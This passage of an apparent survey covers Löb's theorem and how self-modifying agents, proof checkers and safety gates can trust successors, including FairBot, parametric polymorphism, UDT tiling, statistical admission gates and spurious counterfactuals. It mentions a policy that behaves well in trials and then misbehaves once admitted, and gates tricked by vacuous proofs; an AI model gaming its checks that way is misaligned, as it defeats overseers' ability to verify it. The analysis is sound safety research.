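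If a time-limited agent had a general proof that everything it proves within its time budget is true, it would also prove false statements. It can still justify trusting its proofs for one budget at a time, but nobody knows exactly how much computation that takes.

### A program that cooperates with its twin

Critch mainly applies the theorem to a case where the implication from "provable" to "true" is available. In the game described earlier, each of two programs reads the other's code, then either takes 1 unit for itself or gives 3 to the other. The program FairBot$_k$ searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other program will give to it. It gives if it finds one and takes otherwise.

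When two copies of FairBot$_k$ play each other, each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to take. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted this outcome or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Let $p(k)$ be the statement that FairBot$_k$ gives to its copy. If a proof of $p(k)$ with at most $k$ symbols exists, FairBot$_k$ finds it and gives, so $p(k)$ is true. $S$ can read this off the code:

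$$S \vdash \text{for all } k,\; \Box_k\, p(k) \to p(k).$$

By bounded Löb, $S$ proves $p(k)$ for all sufficiently large $k$, and both programs give. If $S$ is sound, this carries no risk, because FairBot$_k$ never gives to a program that takes. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each is built to give when it finds a proof that the other gives. An extra space in one program's text doesn't stop them from giving, as it would with the program that compares texts.

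In the Löbian obstacle, a proof in $S$ that an action is safe does not make the action safe. FairBot's code, by contrast, does make $p(k)$ true if a proof is found, so $S$ can prove this implication as a fact about a program, without assuming that its own proofs are sound.

The same mechanism can also produce bad outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues consider CupodBot, which gives *unless* it finds a proof that the other program takes. For large enough budgets, two copies of CupodBot both take, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because "my twin takes" is now the statement that becomes true once a proof of it exists. A safety gate that approves an action unless it can prove harm could behave in a similarly surprising way if the system it evaluates also acts on proofs about the gate.

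When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot takes and CupodBot gives, whatever the budget. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by symmetry. The axioms of their system treat the names of the two actions alike, so swapping the names throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is FairBot with the names swapped, so the two must play opposite actions. FairBot never gives to a program that takes, so it must be the one that takes.

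FairBot also gives to programs that give to everyone, although taking would pay more. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would take when facing a program that always takes. If the other program is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which Peano Arithmetic can't do without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore does this check in PA(1), which adds that assumption. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) lists the existence of a version with limited computing power as an open problem.

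### The correction of 2026 and the missing budget

The published proof of bounded Löb had a gap. According to Levine, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in 2026 while auditing a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July.

Levine doesn't describe the gap, but his survey mentions an "internal domination" condition that the theorem requires. This suggests that $S$ must be able to prove that the budget $f$ grows fast enough. The 2016 statement requires only that $f$ does grow fast enough, and the following example shows that this condition is too weak. Let $f(k)$ be $k$ if $S$ has no proof of a contradiction with at most $k$ symbols, and 0 if it has one. If $S$ is consistent, $f(k)$ is always $k$, which grows fast enough. $S$ can also prove $\Box_{f(k)}\bot \to \bot$ for all $k$, because either no proof of a contradiction fits within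 $k$ symbols, or the budget is 0 and no proof is that short. The 2016 statement would then imply that $S$ proves a contradiction. The stricter condition rules out this example, because $S$ would have to prove that $f$ keeps growing, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

FairBot's budget is $k$, and $S$ can easily prove that $k$ grows, so this example doesn't threaten the cooperation result. Duclaux and colleagues have also proved that FairBot cooperates with itself for a concrete system, Peano Arithmetic with one added axiom about the names of the actions. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this matters little for correctness because the checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

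What remains open is how large $k$ has to be. Levine's first open problem is to find the smallest function $F$ for which

$$S \vdash_{\le k} (\Box P \to P) \quad\text{implies}\quad S \vdash_{\le F(k,|P|)} P,$$

where $\vdash_{\le k}$ means provable in at most $k$ symbols and $|P|$ is the length of $P$. In the ten-line proof, most of the extra length probably comes from line 9. There $S$ has to verify an encoded copy of the proof of line 8, and this copy includes the whole $k$-symbol proof of the assumption. One would expect this to cost some modest power of $k$, but the constants matter a great deal to anyone who has to choose a budget.

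Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system, and then for a numerical threshold above which two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate. As a first step, he suggests running bounded proof searches in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked for a general logic of bounded provability that tracks proof lengths. Without a numerical threshold, an engineer who gives two controllers a budget of a million symbols can't tell from the theorem whether they will cooperate or both run out of time.

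## Ways to trust a successor without proving one's own soundness

Löb's theorem stops Monday's valve program from approving Tuesday's merely because Tuesday's program will act on proofs. But if Tuesday's program writes out a complete $S$-proof that its next action is safe, a checker can still go through the proof line by line without using the soundness schema. One way around this limit is therefore to make every program submit its proofs one at a time, instead of having programs approve each other in advance.

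### A checker that never changes

Suppose the engineers install a small proof checker between the program and the valve. Let $I$ be the condition that the level is at most 9 and the checker's code is intact. The valve opens fully by default. The program may choose another outflow only by submitting an $S$-proof that if $I$ holds now, it will hold after the next step. The engineers then argue once, from outside, that $I$ holds at the start and that no permitted step can make it false, because $S$ proves only truths. Their argument assumes that $S$ is sound, and no program has to prove it.

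This probably covers most of what engineers want from a successor. The new program can have a better rainfall forecast, or a neural network that nobody understands, and the argument stays the same because it doesn't depend on how the program finds its proofs. Proof assistants have worked like this since Robin Milner built LCF at Stanford in 1972. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes the pattern as an untrusted front end that produces evidence and a small trusted checker that validates it. The drawbacks seem bearable. The program can't take a safe action if it doesn't find the proof in time, and it can't act faster than the checker.

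The main objection is that the checker can never change, even though chips go out of production and people find bugs in checkers. Condition $I$ also forbids the program to install a better checker, even one that everybody would prefer. And the clause about the checker's code is a claim about hardware. If heat can flip a bit in the checker whatever the valve does, then no action provably preserves $I$, and the engineers must either assume the fault never happens or accept a probability instead of a proof.

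### Replacing the checker with a faster one

A new checker that proves nothing new causes no difficulty of Löb's kind. Let $C'$ be the new checker, and suppose the old one confirms a proof that, for every statement $P$,

$$C' \text{ accepts } P \;\to\; \Box P.$$

This is a claim about what a program accepts and which proofs exist. It doesn't require inferring $P$ from $\Box P$, so $S$ may well be able to prove it. If it does, anyone who relied on the old checker can rely on $C'$ to the same extent.

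The theorem prover Milawa, which Jared Davis completed in 2009, can hand over to a more capable proof checker without proving its own soundness. Its core checker accepts only very small logical steps. Davis wrote a series of more capable checkers, and Milawa switches to the next one only after verifying that whatever the new checker accepts has a proof in the original system. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used a different prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it. That result assumes that HOL4 is sound and that a mathematical model of the processor is accurate.

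Other projects verify checkers for much stronger logics, and each relies on an assumption that Gödel's theorem makes hard to avoid. Candle is a version of the prover HOL Light, verified in HOL4 down to machine code. HOL4 and Candle use essentially the same logic, which can't prove its own consistency, so the soundness theorem assumes a universe of sets rich enough to interpret the logic. MetaCoq includes a type checker for much of the language of Rocq (formerly Coq), written and verified in Rocq. The proof takes as an axiom that every computation in that language terminates, which would imply that the logic is consistent.

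Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean. When Mario Carneiro described it in 2024, it could already check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but its correctness proof was unfinished. A finished proof would show that the checker follows Lean's rules. The consistency of those rules would still rest on a stronger set theory.

This is a good trade-off for engineers. MetaCoq's developers reported about one critical bug a year in Coq. They attributed these bugs to the implementation and considered the underlying theory stable. Verification therefore covers the part that tends to fail and leaves unproved a claim that few logicians doubt.

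### A gate that can change its own rules

Amin applies the same discipline to programs that rewrite the language they run in. A proposer (a person, a search procedure or a language model) submits a change with evidence, and a gate accepts or rejects the change. In the main example, the change alters an interpreter, the program that runs other programs. The evidence is a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, which roughly means that it adds new behaviour without changing existing results.

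One change that the gate admits gives meaning to expressions with a number in the function position, so `(2 3 4)` evaluates to the product 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no proof that it is a conservative extension. The interpreters form a tower in which each level runs the one below. A program can change a gate's policy for admitting changes if the gate one level up admits that change.

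This goes further than Milawa, since the criterion for admission can change as well as the machinery. But it avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem only because a fixed, independent kernel outside the tower checks the proofs.

A conservative extension can still be unsafe. Suppose a malformed command stops the valve program with an error, and the error handler opens the valve. An extension that gives the command a meaning would prevent the error, so the valve could stay shut. To keep the tank safe, the gate's policy would have to be the valve contract or something similar. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates are inherently incompatible.

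### Trusting the same system with one step less

None of this helps a program approve successors in advance on the grounds that they act on proofs. The descending chain of systems allows that, but someone must fix its length at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains a construction without a fixed length, which they called parametric polymorphism.

Its system, $T_\kappa$, is Peano Arithmetic with a name $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement $\varphi(\kappa)$ it has the axiom

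$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \bigl(\Box_\kappa\, \varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\bigr),$$

where $\Box_\kappa$ stands for provability in $T_\kappa$ itself. So whatever the system proves about $\kappa$ is true of $\kappa - 1$. If $\kappa$ is 0, the axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n+1$. The system is therefore sound for every value of $\kappa$. It escapes Löb's theorem because it can't prove that $\kappa > 0$, so it never gets the full soundness schema.

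For the tank, let $G(t, \kappa)$ state that the level is at most 10 at every step from $t$ to $t + \kappa$. Each program acts only on a $T_\kappa$-proof that its action leads to $G(t, \kappa)$. The program at step $t$ can prove that its successor will have a proof of $G(t+1, \kappa)$. The axiom turns this into the weaker $G(t+1, \kappa - 1)$, which covers steps $t+1$ to $t+\kappa$. The program can check step $t$ directly, and adding that step gives $G(t, \kappa)$. The axiom shortens the successor's guarantee by one step, but that guarantee also starts one step later, so every generation can use the same system.

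This approach requires dividing the goal into time steps. A goal such as "the operators will eventually fix the leak" has no step count, so nothing makes up for the loss at each handover. Full trust would be undesirable for such goals because it allows the procrastination paradox. A program that trusted its successors completely could leave the leak for the next program, on the grounds that the next program will act only on a proof that someone fixes it. Every later program could reason the same way, and nobody would ever fix the leak.

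According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Fallenstein found a version that uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. It can express goals such as doing something eventually, with the deadline chosen later. This is possible because a countdown from the first infinite ordinal can move first to any finite number, and after that it has to finish. Some goals are still hard to express.

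Another construction, the consistency waterfall, descends for ever without reaching a bottom. Let $\psi(n)$ state that the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. One version defines $T_n$ as Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom

$$\psi(n) \to T_{n+1} \text{ is consistent}.$$

If set theory is consistent, $T_n$ can verify $\psi(n)$ by a finite check, so it proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. No system in the sequence has to prove its own consistency.

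A consistent extension of Peano Arithmetic can't prove a false claim that every number has some checkable property, because it would also prove the counterexample. If the levels and inflows are whole numbers, "no sequence of permitted inflows takes the level above 10" is a claim of this kind. The waterfall therefore handles the tank's actual goal without splitting it into steps. But it doesn't generally justify claims that something will eventually happen. As in the descending chain, a program also can't approve a successor with stronger axioms.

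Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put a related idea into a working prover in 2015. In HOL4, they implemented the principle "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" for higher-order logic by assuming that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinity so big that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. The assumption lets HOL4 build a model of its own logic, and the implementation ensures that $P$ means the same inside the model as outside. Trusting proofs that use the large-cardinal assumption would require a further assumption, so they used an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals for model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. Their work shows that the stronger-system approach can be mechanised, but it requires axioms that seem very remote from practical systems such as water tanks.

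### Dropping a condition of Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions, so a logic that lacks one of these might avoid the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, in which $\Box P$ means that an agent knows or believes $P$. There the third condition, $\Box P \to \Box\Box P$, is called positive introspection, which means that an agent that knows $P$ knows that it knows $P$.

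Standard logics of knowledge also contain $\Box P \to P$, since nobody can know something false. If the logic allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then yields $\Box P$ for every $P$, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief instead assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, $\neg\Box\bot$. This assumption is still too strong, because Löb's theorem then gives $\Box\bot$, as it does for a system that proves its own consistency.

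Game theorists can't ban self-reference as a logician could, because they define common knowledge of $P$ through a sentence that amounts to "$P$, and everybody knows this sentence". Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. He takes self-reference as given, and the first two derivability conditions hold in every normal modal logic, so positive introspection is the obvious assumption to give up.

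That may be reasonable for a theory of human belief, because people often know things without being aware that they know them. It is less clear how it would help a controller that searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic. There the third condition is a fact about what Peano Arithmetic can prove, so a modeller can't choose to leave it out. Avoiding it requires a different prover. Dan Willard has constructed arithmetics that prove their own consistency in a restricted sense, but they are too weak to prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

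### Trust held outside the logic

Another response is to leave the logic unchanged and deny that there is an obstacle. A program that acts on $S$-proofs already behaves as if $S$ were sound. The soundness of $S$ isn't a theorem of $S$, and arguably couldn't be, since it concerns how the sentences of $S$ relate to the world. If the program trusts its own proofs without such a theorem, it has the same reason to trust a successor's. People seem to do this when they rely on someone else's arithmetic.

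It is hard to say how the outside trust would change what the program does. If the program still acts only on $S$-proofs, the trust never affects an action, and the program rejects the successor as before. If the engineers add "$S$ is sound" as an axiom, the program is again at the top of a descending chain and still can't approve a copy of itself.

The engineers could instead change the rule for acting, so that the program may install any successor that follows the same rule. A program can then approve a copy of itself without proving anything about proofs. But this rule is easy to get wrong. If each installation takes one step with the valve shut, a series of programs could keep installing one another while the level climbs past 10. Requiring a proof that $I$ holds throughout every step, including installations, prevents this. The engineers' argument is then the same as for the fixed checker,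 with the trust built into the rule. That seems a good solution for a tank, but the program itself hasn't proved that the trust is justified.

### Reasoning about a successor one cannot predict

A program usually can't approve a successor by listing its future actions and checking each one, because it can't work out in advance what a better decision-maker will decide. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares aim for reliable reasoning about future versions even when these are far more intelligent than the reasoner. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters cleverer than their author.

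Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could tell from the way it searched that it was trying to win. In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule that a program may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. For example, the program may use "for every action $b$, if the successor takes $b$, then $b$ keeps the level at or below 9", but it may not rely on a prediction of which $b$ the successor will take.

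The valve contract already satisfies this rule, since it bounds the successor's outflows without predicting any of them. Vingean reflection is therefore better understood as a test for proposed remedies than as a remedy. A proof that simulates the successor fails the test, while one that starts from the claim that the successor acts on proofs passes but then faces the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

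### A tiling theorem for expected utility

The theorem that recent work cites as DHR25 replaces proof with expected utility. Demski and colleagues consider updateless decision theory in its first version, UDT 1.0. Write $\pi^*$ for the agent's actual policy, $u$ for utility and $\pi^*(o) = a$ for "I respond to observation $o$ with action $a$". For each observation, the agent picks the action with the highest

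$$E\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\bigr),$$

where the expectation uses the agent's prior beliefs and doesn't take the observation into account. In effect, the agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Some actions are self-modifying, because they fix the agent's response to another observation. Theorem 3 is that no self-modifying action $a_m$ looks better than the best ordinary action:

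$$E\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{a \text{ ordinary}} E\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\bigr).$$

Suppose the valve program faces one decision in the evening and another in the morning, and in the evening it could rewrite its morning response. The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes exactly one response to a different observation and can't force further rewrites.
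- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewriting the morning response has the same expected utility as pretending to rewrite it while already having that response.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Suppose the program calculates the best pair of evening and morning actions and assumes that it will take whichever morning action the calculation picks. It must then expect at least the value of the best pair.
- **Action coordination.** The program is certain that the best morning action considered alone is also part of the best pair.
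- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The program is certain that its actions come from the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which actions these are.

The proof applies the assumptions one at a time. By fairness, a rewrite is worth as much as a pretended rewrite combined with a fixed morning action, which can't be worth more than the best pair with an ordinary evening action. Faith in joint argmax replaces the fixed morning action with "whatever the calculation picks", and action coordination reduces that calculation to the ordinary morning decision. The program already knows that it will make the morning decision that way, so the condition adds nothing, and the rewrite is worth no more than an ordinary evening action.

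Action coordination excludes cases that cause trouble for UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between and a notice that this is the second try. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5 and one of each pays nothing. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will choose red and get \$5, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

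The strongest assumption is probably faith in joint argmax, which requires that the agent not underestimate how well it will do in the morning, even if it doesn't know what it will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement. The proof also relies on probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which need a theory of their own. The conclusion is only about preference, so the agent may still choose a rewrite that is exactly tied with an ordinary action. The theorem also doesn't favour good goals, since an agent that valued spills would be equally content to stay as it is.

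*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption. If the agent can misjudge the value of its future choice by up to $\varepsilon$, a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. For an agent that learns from repeated rounds, the paper argues that the average advantage of rewriting tends to zero. Its main version still assumes that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in the other. An alternative version drops this condition but requires the agent to explore.

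A guarantee that the average advantage of rewriting tends to zero is weak when a rewrite is irreversible. Suppose rewriting looks better by a fixed amount only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average advantage still tends to zero because these rounds become ever rarer. But the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in the first round, and a single bad rewrite may do permanent harm.

### Admitting changes on statistical evidence

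A gate can also require trials when no proof is available. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, describes an architecture called SEA. The underlying language model stays frozen. Only the surrounding software and a small adapter that steers the model can change, and each change must pass a statistical test that draws on a fixed error budget.

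An anytime-valid test remains valid however often someone looks at the results, which matters for a system that inspects itself continually. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 unit, on repeated trials that compare the new valve program with the old one. Each win for the new program multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.5, so eight wins in a row from the start raise it above 20. If the new program wins no more than half the time, the expected stake never grows, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A gate that admits the program once the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of admitting a program that is no better than the old one.

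Repeated changes have to share the error budget. One schedule gives the $k$-th proposal a fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of the budget, and these fractions add up to 1. If the total budget is 5 percent, the tenth proposal gets about 0.045 percent, so the stake must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row. Unlike the descending chain, this process has no fixed number of handovers, but the evidence required keeps rising.

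SEA's measured gains were modest on a test set of 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems for AI systems to fix. Compared with a control in which SEA's mechanisms did nothing, the number of solved tasks rose from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. The choice of base model mattered more than SEA did. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of four or five tasks could easily be partly due to chance. The figures also don't measure how often the gate admitted a harmful change.

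SEA doesn't claim that its guarantees survive self-modification. It uses published theorems that assume the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner, and treats the extension to an agent that produces both as an open conjecture. For instance, the agent writes some of the tests that guide its search. SEA keeps the official tests for the final measurement and accepts an agent-written test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. This requirement filters out tests that pass even without a repair, but a test can also fail for the wrong reason.

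The gate avoids Löb's theorem because it relies on the successor behaving after admission as it did in the trials, rather than on the successor's proofs. But the diagonal policy would do as well as the careful rule in any number of trials, then shut the valve once admitted.

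## Conditionals that are true only because the action is not taken

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the conditional is vacuously true, whatever B is. For instance, the careful valve rule never shuts the valve at level 9. So it is true that if the rule shuts the valve at level 9, the tank will be empty an hour later, and also true that if it does so, the tank will overflow. Neither conditional describes what shutting the valve would do to the water.

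A vacuous conditional, which is true only because the action is not taken, doesn't show what would happen if the action were taken. An agent outside its world rarely confuses the two. But an agent that reasons about a world containing its own code may be able to prove that it won't take some action, and it can then prove every statement of the form "if I take this action, then X". A false conclusion about what an action would lead to, validly derived from the fact that the agent doesn't take it, is called a spurious counterfactual.

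### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program `A`, the world is a program `U` that returns the payoff, and each has access to the other's text:

```
A():
    for a limited time, look for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
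    if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The program takes the \$10 unless it can prove that the \$5 is better. If the agent has enough time, it finds a proof and takes the \$5, although the program seems reasonable and one would expect the search to fail.

Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, the payoff is 5, and if it takes the 10, the payoff is 0". Suppose the agent's formal system $S$ has a proof of $P$ that is short enough for the agent to find. The agent then takes the 5 and the payoff is 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. This reasoning can be carried out in $S$ from the two programs, so $S$ proves $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem, $S$ also proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

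There is no error in $S$. It also proves that taking the 10 pays 10, which is obvious from the text of `U`. The two claims about the 10 are compatible because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. A longer search doesn't help, because it allows the agent to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because the agent takes the \$5 when it finds a proof and the \$10 by default. An agent that treats the two options more equally could look for any proof that establishes both payoffs, shortest first, and take the better bill. It would get the \$10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if we replace `U` with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

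### Actions with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To evaluate an action $A$ by conditioning, it needs

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take $A$, the probability of any outcome conditional on $A$ is $0/0$. Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that knows its own code and its inputs would also know its action.

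Since $0/0$ is undefined, the agent's other beliefs do not restrict the missing value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same difficulty for an AI system that only answers questions. If a question's scenario contradicts the system's training data, any probability could appear valid.

Because hardware can fail, no agent is ever completely certain what it will do. This uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to turn out badly because it would be insane by then, so it keeps going left.

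The error can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose the valve program always opens the valve at level 9, and only a power cut, which also stops the upstream pump, ever shuts it at that level. Given that the valve is shut at level 9, the inflow must be 0, so the probability of a spill is 0. But if the program shut the valve while the pump was running, the level could reach 11.

### Gates that block and gates that permit

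We adapt Demski and Garrabrant's proof to safety gates, which they don't discuss. Suppose a policy proposes an action, and a gate searches for an $S$-proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that harm follows if the action happens. If the gate finds one, it blocks the action. Otherwise it carries the action out.

Write $a$ for "the action happens" and $H$ for "the tank spills". If there is a short enough proof of $a \to H$, the gate blocks the action, so $a$ is false and $a \to H$ is vacuously true. $S$ can establish this from the gate's code:

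$$\Box_k(a \to H) \;\to\; (a \to H).$$

By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, if $k$ is large enough, $S$ proves $a \to H$ within the limit. The gate finds the proof and blocks the action.

This holds for any action. If the level is 5 and the policy proposes to open the valve fully, the next level would be at most 4, yet the gate can still validly prove that the tank spills if the valve opens. In practice, a gate with a small search limit would probably never find such a proof, and $S$ might not contain a description of the gate at all. But engineers would naturally raise the limit and add the description.

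A gate that blocks too much can be unsafe. At level 9, if the gate blocks the proposal to open the valve, the valve stays shut and an inflow of 2 raises the level to 11, causing a spill. The gate blocked the proposal because of a proof that opening the valve would cause a spill.

Under the reverse rule, the gate looks for a proof of $a \to G$, where $G$ means that the tank stays safe, and carries out the action only if it finds one. If $S$ proves only truths, then $a \to G$ is true, and acting makes $a$ true, so $G$ is true as well. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, an online essay about agents that search for proofs, relies on the same fact. If a sound system proves that an action yields at least a certain utility, and the agent takes that action, then the agent gets at least that much.

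Löb's theorem supplies a proof for the blocking gate because that gate, on finding a proof, prevents the action and so makes the conditional true. The theorem doesn't do this for the permitting gate, because finding a proof there makes only the "if" part true, and whether the tank stays safe still depends on the water.

The permitting gate is therefore the better design, but the argument for it holds only if $S$ is sound, including its axioms about the tank. If the real inflow can exceed 2, $S$ can prove false statements and the gate can approve a spill.

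The gate itself also has to act on the proof. Suppose instead that it only adds actions to an approved list, and $S$ can prove that this month's program never shuts the valve at level 9. Then "If the valve shuts at level 9 this month, the tank stays safe" is vacuously true, and the gate adds the action to the list. Next month's program may consult the list, shut the valve at level 9 and cause a spill.

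Comparing actions brings the problem back, because at least one of them won't happen. Consider a gate on Fallenstein and Soares's pattern, where the suggester must prove its action at least as good as a default, here opening the valve fully. Let the utility $U$ be 1 if the tank stays safe and 0 if it spills, and suppose the gate accepts proofs of

$$(\text{default} \to U = 0) \;\text{ and }\; (\text{suggestion} \to U \ge 0).$$

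If the suggester submits such a proof, the gate takes the suggestion. The first conditional is then vacuously true, and the second is true because $U$ is never negative. If $S$ can prove how the suggester searches, such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, even if the suggestion is to shut the valve at level 9. Fallenstein and Soares use a formula for expected utility that takes the action as an input. This avoids the problem as long as the proofs are about the formula.

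Finally, a gate may find no proof for any proposal, and it still has to do something. In the tank example, doing nothing could mean leaving the valve shut. The fallback therefore needs its own safety proof. If the fallback is to open the valve fully, the proof is easy, because doing so at any level up to 10 leads to a level of at most 9.

### Acting against proofs of one's own action

One remedy for the five-and-ten problem is to prevent $S$ from proving what the agent won't do. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov, gives the agent a rule for this, known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether $S$ proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. The model assumes an oracle, an idealised device that immediately reports whether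 $S$ proves a given statement.

With this rule the agent takes the \$10. $S$ proves that taking the \$10 pays \$10. If it also proved that taking the \$10 pays \$0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the \$10, and the rule would make the agent take it. $S$ would then have proved something false, so a sound $S$ proves only the correct payoffs. The permitting gate gets a similar benefit without an extra rule. If $S$ had a short proof that the gate won't carry out a proposed action, the conditional "if the action happens, the tank stays safe" would also have a short proof, and the gate would carry out the action.

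*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that lack the rule. For each action, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a known order and records the first one it can prove. The paper proves that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the list for the \$10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the \$5 bill starts with 5, the agent takes the \$5.

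If both lists start with 10, the agent takes the \$10. A proof that it won't take the \$10 would make it record a payoff of 10 for that bill and then take it, because Benson-Tilsen breaks ties in favour of the later action. He showed that starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. This order is another form of the chicken rule, so in his model only that rule gives the guarantee.

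He isn't satisfied with the rule because it looks like deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only force the probability to be infinitesimal.

The chicken rule also prevents some safety proofs. If a valve program follows the rule and has shutting the valve as an option, it will shut the valve at level 9 whenever $S$ proves that it never does. So a sound $S$ can't prove that the program never shuts the valve at that level, however carefully the rest of the program is written. Engineers could certify the program in a stronger system or add a guard that limits the outflow, since $S$ can prove that the guard works without proving which option the program chooses.

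### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski presented the Troll Bridge puzzle, which is based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying gives a payoff of 0 and crossing safely gives 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is $-10$.

In the purely logical version, the bad reason is that $S$ is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses only if $S$ proves that crossing pays 10. Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is $-10$". $S$ can reason as follows:

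1. Suppose that $S$ proves $Q$ and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only on a proof that crossing pays 10. Together with $Q$, this gives a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
3. $S$ also proves that the agent does cross, because it can reproduce the finite search that led to crossing.
4. $S$ is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is $-10$.

So $S$ proves $\Box Q \to Q$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $Q$. The agent therefore does not cross. That decision is defensible, since the agent can't prove that $S$ is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the proof that the bridge would blow up is strange, because if $S$ is consistent, the bridge would hold.

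An agent that weighs probabilities might accept a small risk and cross. Suppose such an agent gives probability 1 to anything $S$ proves and follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise, it crosses only if the expected payoff is above 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

If $S$ proves $Q$, the expected payoff of crossing is $-10$ whenever it is defined. The agent would then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So $S$ again proves $\Box Q \to Q$, and $Q$ follows. The agent is now certain that crossing ends badly, even if it would otherwise think the chicken rule very unlikely to apply. It would not cross even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only a millionth of a unit.

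The five-and-ten problem can be blamed on the agent knowing too much about its own action, but in Troll Bridge the spurious proof uses the rule that limits this knowledge. The agent treats "only a broken version of me would do this" as evidence about the bridge. This can be defended, since an outsider who saw the agent cross would be right to expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding. Although the set-up is artificial, it is a reason to doubt the rule as a general account of what would happen.

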